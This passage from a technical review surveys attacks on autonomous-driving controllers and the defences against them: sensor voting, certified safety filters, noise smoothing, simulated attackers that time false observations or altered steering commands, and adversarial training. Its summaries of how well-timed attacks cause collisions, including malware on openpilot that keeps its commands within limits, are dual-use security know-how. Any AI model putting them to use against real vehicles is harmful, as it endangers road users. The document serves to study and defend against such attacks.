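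The information available to the controller affects the margin even more than the shape of the set does. The margin of 0.64 applies when the controller sees each disturbance and attack before choosing its action. If it sees only the current state, which is closer to a car's situation, the best margin falls to 0.16. In both cases the controller knows the true state, so the proof doesn't cover perception attacks. A larger margin may also require a smaller safe set, which leaves less room for normal operation.

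### Combining sensors when one may be false

A car can defend against perception attacks by comparing several sensors. Suppose three sensors measure the lane position, each with a known maximum error. Each reading gives an interval that must contain the true position, unless an attacker has falsified that sensor. If at most one sensor is falsified, the true position lies in at least two of the three intervals. The software keeps the range from the lowest to the highest position that lies in at least two intervals.

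In this example the car is 5 centimetres left of the centre. All figures are in centimetres, with left as positive.

| Attack | Camera | Lidar | Satellite positioning | Combined range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 to 30 | −5 to 15 | −40 to 60 | −10 to 30 |
| Satellite position far off | −10 to 30 | −5 to 15 | 80 to 180 | −5 to 15 |
| Satellite position slightly off | −10 to 30 | −5 to 15 | 20 to 120 | −5 to 30 |
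| Lidar off | −10 to 30 | 40 to 60 | −40 to 60 | −10 to 60 |

A large falsification achieves nothing, because the false interval overlaps neither of the others and the software can discard that sensor. A false interval that just overlaps a genuine one is more effective. Falsifying the lidar does the most harm in this example because it is the most precise sensor, and the car is left with the two less precise ones. If the car steers to keep the middle of the combined range on the lane centre, this attack holds it 20 centimetres right of centre.

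Each end of the combined range lies in two of the three intervals, so at least one interval contains both ends. The range is therefore no wider than the widest interval, which is 100 centimetres. The middle of the range is never more than 50 centimetres from the true position, no matter what the attacker does to the one false sensor or for how long.

Even without an attack, this method makes the car's position estimate less precise. The three genuine intervals overlap in a range 20 centimetres wide, but the software has to use a 40-centimetre range because it can't assume that all three are genuine. The guarantee no longer holds if two sensors give false readings, since their intervals can overlap at a false position and exclude the true one.

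### When false sensors outnumber genuine ones

Lane position is a simple example because all three sensors measure it directly, but often each sensor reveals only part of the vehicle's state. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this harder case. The attacker in the paper knows the system, its true state and the defence, and can falsify up to $s$ sensors by any amount, but cannot switch to different sensors later.

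The software collects readings over several steps and uses a model to find which states could have produced them. It treats a state as plausible if the readings from at most $s$ sensors are inconsistent with it. If the software could still determine the state after losing any $2s$ sensors, only the true state is plausible and the attack has no effect. If it could do so after losing any $s$ sensors but not any $2s$, a finite number of false states may look equally plausible.

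The safety filter then picks the safe command closest to the intended one. A command is safe if, for every plausible state, the distance to each boundary of the safe set shrinks by no more than a fixed fraction per step. If the fraction is 10 per cent, a vehicle one metre from a boundary must be at least 90 centimetres from it at the next step. Engineers call this kind of rule a control barrier function condition.

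Finding every plausible state can take too long. Tan and colleagues simulated a system with 11 sensors, five of them compromised, which gives 462 possible sets of false sensors. Their faster method splits the system's motion into independent components and takes a vote among the sensors on the value of each one. Only nine sensors can observe any one component, and five of those may be false, so a majority vote could choose the attacker's value. The software therefore keeps every value with at least four votes, which leaves no more than two per component. It then assumes the worst value of each component separately, even if no plausible state contains all of those values.

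The result is safe but more cautious than necessary. In the simulation, the intended commands took an unstable system out of its safe set, while the fast filter kept it inside but made larger changes to the commands. The sensors had no noise, and Tan and colleagues leave noisy sensors for later work. The system also had a separate actuator for every state, so a safe command always existed. A car, however, has only steering, throttle and brakes, so it cannot move directly sideways.

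If a designer knows which sensors the attacker can't reach, voting is unnecessary. Lin and colleagues add a second controller that uses only protected sensors and corrects the main controller's commands. In their circuit example, they could prove the system safe only after adding the second controller. They assume that the protected sensors are perfect, but some of the second controller's coefficients were in the hundreds of thousands, so even slight measurement noise could cause violent corrections.

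### Commands that are safe for every possible state

Voting and protected sensors both require some readings that the attacker does not change. A car that relies on one camera may have no such readings, but its software can still be safe if the attacker can change the image only slightly. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) describes a safety filter for this situation. It assumes that the attacker knows the neural network that estimates the vehicle's state and can change each of the network's inputs by up to $\epsilon$ at every step.

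The filter works in four stages:

1. It considers all the inputs within $\epsilon$ of the one it received. The true input must be among them.
2. A verification tool computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the network's output over all these inputs.
3. The filter widens the bounds by the largest error the network makes without an attack. The result is a box that must contain the true state.
4. If the intended command is safe for every state in the box, the filter lets it through. Otherwise it substitutes the command with the best worst case.

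The filter checks whether a command is safe by using a table that Rober and colleagues compute in advance. For each state, the table gives the smallest safety margin the vehicle will ever have if it always takes the best possible action under the worst possible natural disturbances.

The proof shows that a vehicle that starts in the safe set stays there, under two assumptions about states near the edge of the set. The first is that neighbouring states there all benefit from the same direction of control. For example, steering right helps every car near the left edge of a lane. The second is that $\epsilon$ and the network's ordinary error are small enough that the states in danger lie in one such region whenever the filter steps in. If the box is so wide that the car could be close to either edge, steering right might save it or put it off the road. Designers can check the first assumption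 in advance, but the vehicle has to check the size of the box as it drives, because some images are easier to manipulate than others.

Part of the box may even extend beyond the edge. Rober and colleagues saw this in a simulation of an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second on a runway 20 metres wide. Without the filter, an attack with $\epsilon = 0.021$ steered the aircraft off the runway. With the filter, the box still crossed the edge for about three metres of the journey, but the filter responded with a full right turn, the correct action for every possible position. The aircraft stayed on the runway, as did all 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the observations.

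The filter recalculates the box at every step, so it restricts the vehicle most where an attack could mislead it most. In a one-dimensional test where the readings were far easier to manipulate near one edge, the filter intervened near that edge but let the system approach the other freely. An older method, which assumes the same maximum error everywhere, kept the system equally far from both edges.

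Scaling this up to a car would be hard. The aircraft's images had only 8 by 16 pixels, and each step took 32 of the 100 milliseconds available. The table also grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the aircraft's three variables would need a million entries, and six would need a trillion. The guarantee also depends on the network's ordinary error, which designers measure after training, and fog or an unfamiliar road could push the error above the measured value. A small $\epsilon$ also doesn't describe a sticker on a sign, which changes a few pixels a great deal.

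### Adding noise to certify a minimum reward

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes a defence that adds random noise to every observation before the policy receives it. The method provides a provable minimum reward and needs no model of the vehicle or its policy. Adversarial training can also make a policy more robust, but it doesn't by itself prove a minimum reward.

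The attacker has a total budget $B$ for a whole episode, meaning one complete run of the task. If $\epsilon_t$ is the change to the observation at step $t$, the budget is

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert\epsilon_t\rVert^2} \le B ,$$

so $B^2$ is the total attack energy. The attacker may watch everything that happens and save the budget for the most important moments. Suppose the policy succeeds with probability at least $p$ when it receives the noise but no attack. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then under any attack within the budget

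$$P(\text{success}) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value.

| Success rate without an attack | Guaranteed if $B = \sigma$ | Guaranteed if $B = 2\sigma$ | Guaranteed if $B = 3\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61% | 24% | 4% |
| 99% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 86% | 54% |

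The defender adds so much noise that attacked observations are statistically similar to normal ones, so the policy cannot behave very differently in the two cases. The reasoning is close to that for attacks disguised as natural disturbances, where noise hid the attack from the detector. Kumar and colleagues prove that, however the attacker times the attack, the worst case is no worse than using the whole budget on a single number at the first step. This reduces the problem to comparing two bell curves a distance $B$ apart. For tasks with more than two outcomes, they apply the formula to each possible level of reward and combine the results into a minimum average reward.

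They tested the method on four simple tasks, none of which involves driving in traffic:

- Cartpole, in which the policy balances a pole on a moving cart.
- Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill.
- One round of the video game Pong, which lasts about 100 steps.
- The video game Freeway, cut off after 250 steps.

In Cartpole and Pong, the certified minimum reward for the protected policy was higher than the reward an unprotected policy earned under attack. Under the attacks Kumar and colleagues tried, the protected policies also earned much more than their certified minimum. The certificates may be too pessimistic for these tasks, or the attacks may have been weak, and the experiments don't show which. The formula cannot be improved in general, because Kumar and colleagues construct a task and policy for which an attacker does exactly as much harm as the formula allows.

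The policy has to work with noisy observations even when nobody is attacking. More noise strengthens the guarantee for a given success rate, but too much noise lowers the success rate.

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) obtained higher certified minimums in Cartpole and Freeway by using the full distribution of rewards instead of separate thresholds, though the advantage shrank as the noise increased. It also certified policies against attackers who change a limited number of the policy's actions, a form of actuation attack. For this guarantee, the policy must sometimes choose a wrong action at random, even in normal use. In Cartpole, where the only actions are pushing the cart left or right, the policy can recover from a wrong push. At 20 decisions a second, a car that chose a wrong action 1 per cent of the time would do so every five seconds on average.

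### Budgets that renew each period

None of these proofs is written for an attack-energy budget $E$ that renews each period, but most of them cover one anyway.

| Defence | Budget in the proof | Does it cover energy $E$ renewed each period? |
|---|---|---|
| Command limits and input filtering | any commands within the limits | yes, for attacks that act through those commands |
| Interval combination and Tan and colleagues' filter | unlimited, on a few sensors | yes, for attacks on those few sensors |
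| Set game, second controller and GUARDIAN | a cap at every step | yes, if the cap allows a spike of size $\sqrt{E}$ |
| Policy smoothing and ReCePS | a total for one episode | only by adding up every period in the episode |

Converting a renewable budget into a per-step cap makes the defender prepare for a much stronger attacker. With an energy budget of 0.4 for every 40 steps, the cap has to be 0.632, and an attacker who reached it at every step would use an energy of 16 over those 40 steps, 40 times the budget. If the attack biases the steering and the bias is measured in degrees, this attacker could push the hatchback 26 centimetres off centre under its controller. An attacker who keeps to the renewable budget could push it only about 6 centimetres, even by using two periods' budgets back to back. A defence designed for the cap would be safe, but it would restrict the car to guard against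 attacks that the budget rules out.

Reward certificates work less well for long journeys. Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates did not hold up over a full game of Pong, and a drive is much longer. Over half an hour, a budget of 0.4 every two seconds adds up to 360, which raises $B$ from 0.63 for a single period to 19. Keeping $\sigma$ equal to $B$ then takes 30 times as much noise. If the observation is a lane position in metres, the noise would have a standard deviation of 19 metres.

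A designer could instead certify each two-second period separately and add up the risks. For the total risk over the half hour to stay below 1 per cent, the policy could fail under attack in at most one period in 90,000. With $B = \sigma$, the formula then limits failures without an attack to about one period in 12 million. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take nearly 40 million simulated periods without a failure, and the result would have to hold from every state in which a period might begin.

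## Simulated attackers that choose when to strike

Proofs can cover every attack within a budget, but only for models simple enough to analyse. Such models can rarely represent traffic, sliding tyres or neural networks that process camera images. Researchers therefore also program an attacker, run it against a simulated car and count the crashes. Much of this work uses CARLA, which generates camera images of a virtual town and models how the vehicle moves, or SUMO, which simulates traffic using much simpler vehicle models.

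A simulator can repeat the same manoeuvre with and without an attack, and record how far the car strays from its path, how often it crashes and how long the attack takes to cause a crash. It also lets an attacker learn by trial and error, which takes thousands of attempts, too many to stage with real cars.

A simulated crash shows that an attack within the budget can harm the simulated car, but an attacker may fail to cause a crash because it learned badly. A simulated collision rate is therefore a lower limit on the worst case, while most of the theorems about reachable sets and safe controllers give an upper limit.

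### Planning how to spend a budget

In 2019, Lee and colleagues compared two simulated attackers to test whether an attacker does more harm by planning ahead. Both attackers disturb the actions of a trained policy and have full access to its neural network.

The myopic attacker has a cap on each disturbance. At every step, it looks for the permitted disturbance that most reduces the policy's expected reward, as though no further attack would follow. It has no reason to hold back because it can't save anything for later.

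The look-ahead attacker has one energy allowance for a window of several steps. It simulates the policy and its surroundings to the end of the window, calculates a disturbance for each step, and shrinks the disturbances to fit the allowance. It then applies the first disturbance, subtracts its size from the allowance, and replans the remaining steps. Replanning corrects the errors that build up when the forecast is wrong. The allowance resets at the end of the window.

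The main comparison used Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the policy fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. With a budget of 3 over five steps, corresponding to a cap of 0.6 per step, only the look-ahead attacker reduced the reward. With a budget of 5, the myopic attacker also had a visible effect, but the look-ahead attacker did much more damage. The gap narrowed at larger budgets, where both attackers were close to the most harm they could do. Lee and colleagues found the same general pattern in simulated robots that walk, hop or run, but they did not test road driving.

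The two attackers have the same budget for summed attack size, but they can use different amounts of energy. With an allowance of 5 over five steps, the look-ahead attacker can use an energy of up to 25 by using the whole allowance in one step, while the myopic attacker can use at most 5. Some of the look-ahead attacker's advantage could therefore come from extra energy rather than planning.

In practice, the look-ahead attacker did best when it avoided short bursts of strong disturbances. These generally did less harm than weaker disturbances at many steps, because the gaps between bursts gave the policy time to recover. In Lunar Lander, a burst tended to switch off the main engine, but the policy could sometimes restart it in time to avoid a crash. Under a steady attack, the policy never got back to a normal state.

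An attack can lower the reward without causing a crash. One attacked spacecraft touched down, took off again and hovered until the run ended, losing reward because it burned fuel. The equivalent in driving might be a car that goes too slowly, so later studies gave their attackers a more specific goal.

### A few false observations at a junction

*Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) rewards its attacker only for collisions. The simulated car turns left across traffic at a junction without signals, in a run of at most 30 steps. The car's policy controls only acceleration and braking. At each step it receives the car's own speed and direction, and the relative positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles.

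The attacker sees these numbers, the policy's planned action, and how many strikes remain. It decides whether to strike now and which action to try to make the car take instead. A separate algorithm then calculates a small change to the numbers that should make the policy choose that action.

The table gives the share of 100 test runs that ended in a collision, with the average number of attacked steps in brackets. PPO, SAC and TD3 are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, and FNI-RL is one designed to produce safer driving.

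| Training algorithm | No attack | Random false observations | False observations at every step | False observations at chosen steps | Replaced commands at chosen steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 46% (25.8) | 98% (17.4) | 96% (2.5) | 100% (1.6) |
| SAC | 0% | 47% (24.6) | 94% (20.1) | 88% (2.7) | 100% (3.9) |
| TD3 | 20% | 76% (22.2) | 100% (17.4) | 94% (2.0) | 94% (1.9) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 49% (23.9) | 100% (16.7) | 94% (2.8) | 94% (2.8) |

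Two or three well-timed strikes caused almost as many collisions as an attack at every step. Limiting the number of attacked steps therefore gives little protection in a left turn, where only a few steps matter. Attackers allowed up to ten strikes used only about three on average. The safety-oriented policy did no better under attack than the others, although it had almost no collisions without an attack.

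Some of these policies drove poorly even without an attack. The one trained with TD3 crashed in a fifth of its normal runs, and in three quarters of runs with random false observations. The well-timed attacks caused collisions more often in heavier traffic. They did so in 64 to 84 per cent of runs when 0.3 vehicles arrived per second, instead of the usual 0.5, and in 88 to 98 per cent when 0.7 arrived.

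Fan and colleagues describe an attacker that doesn't know the policy's parameters. But both algorithms they use to calculate the false observations use the policy's gradient, which normally requires the network itself or a good copy of it. The attacker must also be able to read and alter data inside the car, so these are not attacks from the roadside.

*Sharpening the Spear*, from 2025, tests better drivers, which crashed in at most 2 per cent of runs without an attack. It adds a second manoeuvre, merging from a slip road, and allows the attacker at most four strikes per run. Each strike can change any input by up to 0.05, though the equivalent in metres depends on how the inputs are scaled. The basic attacker learns from scratch. The guided attacker starts by imitating successful attacks and relies less on imitation as it improves.

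| Training algorithm | Left turn, basic attacker | Left turn, guided attacker | Merging, basic attacker | Merging, guided attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55% | 64% | 83% | 83% |
| SAC | 72% | 81% | 70% | 70% |
| TD3 | 39% | 81% | 66% | 56% |

The TD3 policy's low collision rate at left turns under the basic attacker, 39 per cent, was misleading because it mostly reflected how badly that attacker had learned. A tester who used only the basic attacker would have judged TD3 the safest of the three policies on this manoeuvre, but the guided attacker made it crash twice as often, about as often as the SAC policy. The basic attacker's result also varied by about 23 percentage points between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, while the guided attacker's varied by less than one.

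Adding strikes and enlarging them can also have different effects. The researchers tested another attacker that only imitated earlier attacks. In the left turn, it caused collisions in 51 per cent of runs with a limit of four strikes of size 0.05. Raising the limit to seven increased this to 67 per cent, and doubling the strike size instead increased it to 69 per cent. When the car was merging, raising the limit to seven increased the collision rate from 16 to 53 per cent, but keeping it at four and doubling the strike size lowered the rate to 8 per cent. Larger disturbances should never make the best possible attacker weaker, so this drop is another sign that the attacker was imperfect.

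### Ordinary commands at the wrong moment

An actuation attacker can also exploit timing, even when the car's software limits every command. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) tested this on openpilot, an open-source system that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead while a human driver supervises. Openpilot supported more than 150 car models at the time.

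Their attacker is malicious software that can read the system's internal data and alter its commands. It keeps each command within the limits that openpilot and the car check, which include 2 metres per second squared for acceleration and 3.5 for braking. The attacker needs no training. It uses an analysis of which ordinary actions become dangerous in which situations, such as accelerating close behind a slower car, and alters commands when one of those situations arises.

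Suppose a car should be braking at 3.5 metres per second squared and the attacker makes it accelerate at 2 instead. After 2.5 seconds, an average driver's reaction time according to the literature Zhou and colleagues cite, the car is 17 metres further forward than it should be. This does no harm on an empty road but could cause a collision if the car ahead is 15 metres away, which is why the timing of an attack matters so much.

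In the CARLA simulations, a car controlled by openpilot approached a slower car at 60 miles per hour from 50, 70 or 100 metres away. The car ahead held its speed, slowed down or accelerated. The attacks caused a hazard 83.4 per cent of the time, and 99.7 per cent of the hazards came without any warning. The forward-collision warning never came on during an attack. Steering was the most vulnerable command.

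In this study, a hazard means that the car follows too closely, stops for no reason or leaves its lane, whether or not it crashes. Openpilot sometimes crossed lane lines in these simulations without any attack. The simulator left out the hardware interface that enforces some of the limits in a real car. Zhou and colleagues programmed the attacker to respect those limits, but didn't test whether the interface would have stopped it in some other way. They tested a version of openpilot that was current around 2022.

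Fixed command limits can't separate safe commands from dangerous ones when the same acceleration can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. The limits that Kafash and colleagues calculated for a platoon accounted for the distances between vehicles but made the vehicles much slower to respond. A check that considers the current situation could be less restrictive. Zhou and colleagues recommend placing automatic checks at the last stage of computation, just before the actuators, where an attacker has the fewest opportunities to alter a command after it is checked.

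### One steering attack on three kinds of driver

The junction and openpilot studies leave open whether some driving designs resist attacks better than others. Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, compared three designs on the same simulated motorway in CARLA:

- The modular driver plans a path and uses a feedback controller to follow it.
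- The image-based driver is a single network that turns camera images directly into commands. It learned by reinforcement learning.
- The feature-based driver also learned by reinforcement learning, but it receives eight numbers, including the car's speed, the direction to the next point on the path and the error in its heading.

The car travels at 16 metres per second and has to overtake six cars travelling at 6 metres per second. When not under attack, all three drivers overtook them without a collision in 30 test runs. The attacker tries to cause a side collision. It stays inactive until the car is changing lanes or overtaking, then disturbs the steering at every step. It can't interfere with the throttle or brakes, so the driver can still slow down to avoid a crash.

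All the drivers have smoothed steering. If $c_t$ is the driver's adjustment at step $t$, between −1 and 1, and $\delta_t$ is the attacker's disturbance, the steering command is

$$u_t = 0.1\,(c_t + \delta_t) + 0.9\,u_{t-1}, \qquad |\delta_t| \le \epsilon .$$

The budget $\epsilon$ caps the attacker's disturbance at each step. An attacker with a budget of 1 can change the command by at most a tenth of full steering in one step, but the previous command carries over, so a constant disturbance builds up. After ten steps, or one second, it contributes 65 per cent of $\epsilon$. If the driver did nothing, an attacker with a budget of 1 could turn the steering to about two thirds of its range in that time.

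The three designs failed in different ways:

| Driver | No attack or a small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | precise and stable | highly vulnerable |
| Image-based | less precise | the most resilient to strong disturbances |
| Feature-based | stable | sharply worse above a threshold |

The modular driver's feedback controller corrects small path errors quickly, much as the hatchback's controller did with a one-degree steering bias. Wu and colleagues suggest that learned policies adapt better to strong disturbances. They used this contrast to design the Path Correction System, a defence that adds a learned correction to a modular driver when it detects an attack.

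At a budget of 1, the attack reduced the image-based driver's average reward from 346 to 55, and the car usually hit the first vehicle it tried to overtake. The attack's effect changed abruptly between budgets of 0.25 and 0.75, which suggests that the driver can cancel disturbances up to some threshold but loses control above it.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues reached a different conclusion in an earlier study from the same group, *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, which compared only the modular and image-based drivers and found the modular one more resilient. Most attacks succeeded once the average disturbance exceeded about 0.6 for the modular driver and 0.5 for the image-based one. On average, the attack caused a collision in 1.14 seconds against the modular driver and 0.87 seconds against the image-based one. Both times are shorter than the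 1.25 seconds that the paper gives as the best human reaction time in complex conditions, so a person at the wheel would probably not have reacted in time.

The two conclusions are compatible if the ranking of the designs depends on the attacker's budget. A modular driver can have the higher threshold and still stray further from its path once the attacker exceeds that threshold. In that case, either design can rank first in a test at a single budget.

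A budget of 1 gives the attacker as much influence over the steering as the driver has. According to the theorem by Trodden and colleagues on shared actuators, even a perfect controller must eventually fail against an attacker of roughly this strength. The simulated drivers began to fail at about half that budget, which leaves some room for better controllers, but not much.

The largest budgets may also exceed what real steering can do. In the earlier study, full steering turns the front wheels 70 degrees. If the same range applies here, a disturbance of 1 turns the wheels 7 degrees in a tenth of a second, while the steering limit of Polack and colleagues allows only 2.9 degrees. At 16 metres per second, a steering angle of 7 degrees would also require a sideways acceleration of about 10.8 metres per second squared in a car the length of the hatchback, more than ordinary tyres can usually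 provide. The results for budgets below about 0.4 are therefore easier to apply to a real car.

One version of the attacker had its own camera on the car's roof, while another had only a hidden motion sensor and learned by imitating the version with the camera. The camera attacker did better at every budget, but the motion-sensor attacker could also cause the intended collisions. Both outperformed simpler attackers, including one that struck at the right moments but in random directions. Direction matters as well as timing because random pushes to the left and right partly cancel, especially after smoothing.

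Wu and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't use the internals of the driver's software. But the attacker trained against the same driver in the same simulator, for about 60,000 steps with the camera and 110,000 with the motion sensor. Someone attacking a commercial car would first need a realistic simulation of it, and the results don't show how well an attack trained on an approximate copy would work on the real car.

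### Damage against detection

A strong steering disturbance is also more likely to raise an alarm. Wang and colleagues included this trade-off in training by rewarding their attackers both for pushing a simulated vehicle off its path and for avoiding detection. The simulation contains no other traffic, so they measured path errors rather than collisions.

The researchers trained two attackers with different learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, the same algorithms that trained some of the drivers at the junction.

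| Attacker | Path error, long attacks | Attacked steps detected, long attacks | Path error, short attacks | Attacked steps detected, short attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 3,154 | 7.1% | 3,215 | 13.4% |
| PPO | 1,362 | 8.3% | 1,460 | 15.2% |

The SAC attacker did more damage than the PPO attacker and was detected slightly less often, although it used about two and a half times as much energy. More energy therefore didn't make these attacks easier to detect. The theory of attacks disguised as natural disturbances might suggest otherwise, but it describes the best possible detector, while this alarm checks only the residual. The path error is squared, so the SAC attacker's typical deviation is only about one and a half times the PPO attacker's.

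The detection rates apply to single steps, so the chance of detecting an attack at some point can be much higher. If each attacked step had an independent 8 per cent chance of raising an alarm, an attack of 50 steps would have only about a 2 per cent chance of raising no alarm. Whether the defender would act on a single alarm depends on how many false alarms the detector gives, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

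### Camera attacks on driving networks

An attacker who alters camera images affects the steering less directly than one who alters the steering command, and other parts of the driving software can block the attack. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports tests in CARLA with patches, printed-looking patterns placed in the scene to mislead a network. At first, none of the patches caused the driving agents to steer wrongly.

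The patches could change a network's predictions, but the agents didn't always act on them. One agent, TCP, combines a network with hand-written rules and a feedback controller, and the steering attacks on it succeeded only after the researchers switched the rules off. The rules that use satellite positioning were enough on their own to make steering attacks impossible in at least 30 per cent of the locations in one of CARLA's towns. A second agent, NEAT, was similarly difficult to attack, although an attack eventually pushed it far enough off course to count as a lane violation.

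A test of the network alone would have missed this protection, since it would have recorded a large error in the predicted steering. But the rules rely on inputs such as the satellite position, and an attacker who could also falsify that position might bypass the rules or even exploit them.

*Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, separates the two effects on purpose. Its simulated car has one network that finds the lane and another that chooses the steering angle from the camera image and the detected lane. The attacks target either network with small changes to the image. The thesis measures the immediate error in the steering angle and, in separate closed-loop runs, how often and how soon the car fails. A large steering error may do little harm if the next image corrects it, while small errors may add up.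 (The thesis calls attacks on the second network "control-side", but they still alter the network's inputs and not the steering command, so they are perception attacks.)

Timing matters for camera attacks as well. *AD²* (2026) tests three existing camera attacks in CARLA on Transfuser and Interfuser, two published end-to-end driving agents. It varies the interval between attacked images (1, 4 or 11) and, for one attack, the largest permitted change to a pixel. At an interval of 1, the attacker attacks every image, and at an interval of 11, one image in eleven.

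If an agent treats each image separately, the genuine images give the controller time to correct the last error, as the gaps between bursts did in Lunar Lander. An intermittent attack should then be much weaker than a continuous one. An agent that combines several images might carry the error forward, or might reject the false image because it doesn't match the images around it. Tests at a fixed interval also don't show what an attacker could do by saving the same number of false images for a single bend.

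These tests use CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route that the car completes by a penalty for violations such as collisions. A low score does not by itself show that an attack was dangerous, because a car that stops harmlessly early in the route also scores low, as does one that drives into oncoming traffic. *AD²* also records the car's distance from the lane centre at every image, which gives more information about where the car went.

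Newer driving networks may share weaknesses. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that both single-network agents, such as models that combine vision, language and action, and end-to-end agents with separate modules increasingly rely on the Transformer. Their attack targets the Transformer with changes to the image that people can't see. If such attacks carry over from one network to another, an attacker could prepare on a public model without a copy of the network in the car.

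### Perception and actuation attacks compared

These results do not clearly show which kind of attack is more dangerous. The left turn in Fan and colleagues' study comes closest to a fair comparison, because attackers with the same goal, in the same traffic, either falsified the vehicle's observations or replaced its commands at a few chosen steps. Replaced commands caused collisions in 94 to 100 per cent of runs, and false observations in 88 to 96 per cent.

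This order is to be expected, because a false observation can harm the car only by changing its commands. If the policy reacts only to the current observation, an attacker who can choose any command at the same steps can issue every command that a false observation could cause, and may be able to issue others. Replacing commands should therefore never be the weaker attack.

In the lighter traffic, though, the best false observations made the PPO policy crash in 84 per cent of runs, while replacing its commands made it crash in 78 per cent. The gap could be chance, or the attacker that replaced commands may have learned less well, so a difference of a few percentage points between trained attackers can't show which attack is more effective.

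The argument also depends on the attacker being able to choose any command, and few actuation attackers can. The attacker in Wu and colleagues' simulations had little effect below a budget of about 0.25, and the one in openpilot had to stay within the software's limits. A small false observation, by contrast, can change the command a lot if it makes the network switch from one decision to another.

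The argument also fails for driving software that tracks the car's position over time, because such software can carry one false reading forward for many steps. If an attacker changes only the commands, the readings stay accurate and the controller begins to correct the damage at the next step. This difference favours sustained perception attacks, such as the false lane position that held the hatchback half a metre off centre. It matters less when an attack causes a collision within a second.

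The CARLA patch results suggest the opposite, since rules and controllers stopped many perception attacks that had already misled the network. But those patches could act only through the simulated scene, while Fan and colleagues' attacker could write false numbers directly into the policy's inputs. The difference in results reflects the attackers' access at least as much as the channel they attacked.

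A better test would give one attacker access to both the sensors and the commands, under a single weighted budget, and record where the attacker uses it. The result would probably depend on the manoeuvre, because a left turn leaves a second or two for an attack, while lane keeping on a motorway leaves minutes.

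## Simulated tests of more robust driving systems

A simulated attacker that finds a driving policy's weak moments can also help to correct them. In adversarial training, the attacker disturbs the policy while the policy is still learning, so it learns to handle attacks as well as normal traffic. Usually the attacker learns to defeat the current policy, then the policy learns to withstand the current attacker, and this repeats for a set number of rounds. Unlike the certified policies described earlier, the resulting policy has no proof of robustness, so the evidence for its robustness comes from tests.

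### Why the attacker needs its own goal

Researchers often treat this training as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the driver loses. If $\pi$ is the driver's policy, $\nu$ the attacker's, and $r_t$ the driver's reward at step $t$, the driver solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big].$$

The difficulty is that a driver's reward covers more than crashes. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, which introduced a training method called IGCARL in 2025, and Wei and colleagues, who followed in 2026 with one called CARRL, both reward the driver with

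$$r_t = \frac{v_t}{v_{\max}} - c_t ,$$

where $v_t$ is the car's speed and $c_t$ is 1 if it crashes at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. A run lasts up to 30 steps. A car that drives at full speed and crashes at step 15 has collected 14 points if the run ends there, while a car that never moves collects none. A zero-sum attacker would therefore rather keep the car standing still than make it crash, and the driver would mostly learn to resist being delayed.

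Both methods use a general-sum game instead, in which each side has its own reward. The driver still earns rewards for speed and safety, but the attacker earns a point only for a collision.

Training a driver only against attackers who want collisions gives up one advantage of the zero-sum game. An exact solution to that game guarantees the driver a minimum average reward against every permitted attacker, whatever the attacker wants, including one who wants to strand cars at a junction. Losing this guarantee may matter little in practice, because neural networks rarely solve these games exactly.

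### CARRL: practising against a few well-timed strikes

CARRL stands for criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues tested it in SUMO, on the same kind of left turn that Fan and colleagues used. Training works as follows:

1. The attacker works like the one in Fan and colleagues' study: it chooses when to strike and which acceleration to provoke, and a search using the driver's own network finds a suitable false observation. It may strike at most five times in a run, with a cap on the change to each input.
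2. The attacker learns about timing from every step, but learns which acceleration to aim for only from the steps at which it struck. At the other steps that choice had no effect, so learning from them would only add noise.
3. The driver stores normal and attacked steps in separate memories and takes half of each training batch from each. With five strikes in 30 steps, a random batch of 64 would contain about 11 attacked steps. The balanced batch contains 32.
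4. The driver pays a penalty if an attack changes its behaviour too much.

The penalty in the last step enforces

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid s+\delta)\big)\big] \le 0.1 ,$$

where $s$ is the true observation, $\delta$ the attacker's change, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the driver's choices of acceleration in the two cases. If both choices follow bell curves of the same width, the limit lets an attack shift the average acceleration by about 0.45 standard deviations. The limit applies to the average over attacked steps, so a single strike can still have a larger effect. Calculating the penalty takes both the true and the false observation, which only a simulator can supply, but the finished driver needs only the observation it receives.

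The comparison included PPO and the safety-oriented FNI-RL from the earlier junction tests. It also included SAC-Lag, which adds a safety constraint to SAC, and DARRL, an older form of adversarial training in which the attacker interferes continuously. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Largest change to any input | PPO | FNI-RL | SAC-Lag | DARRL | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
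| no attack | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 18.3% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 82.2% | 56.3% | 31.8% | 51.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 76.7% | 50.5% | 57.8% | 4.4% |
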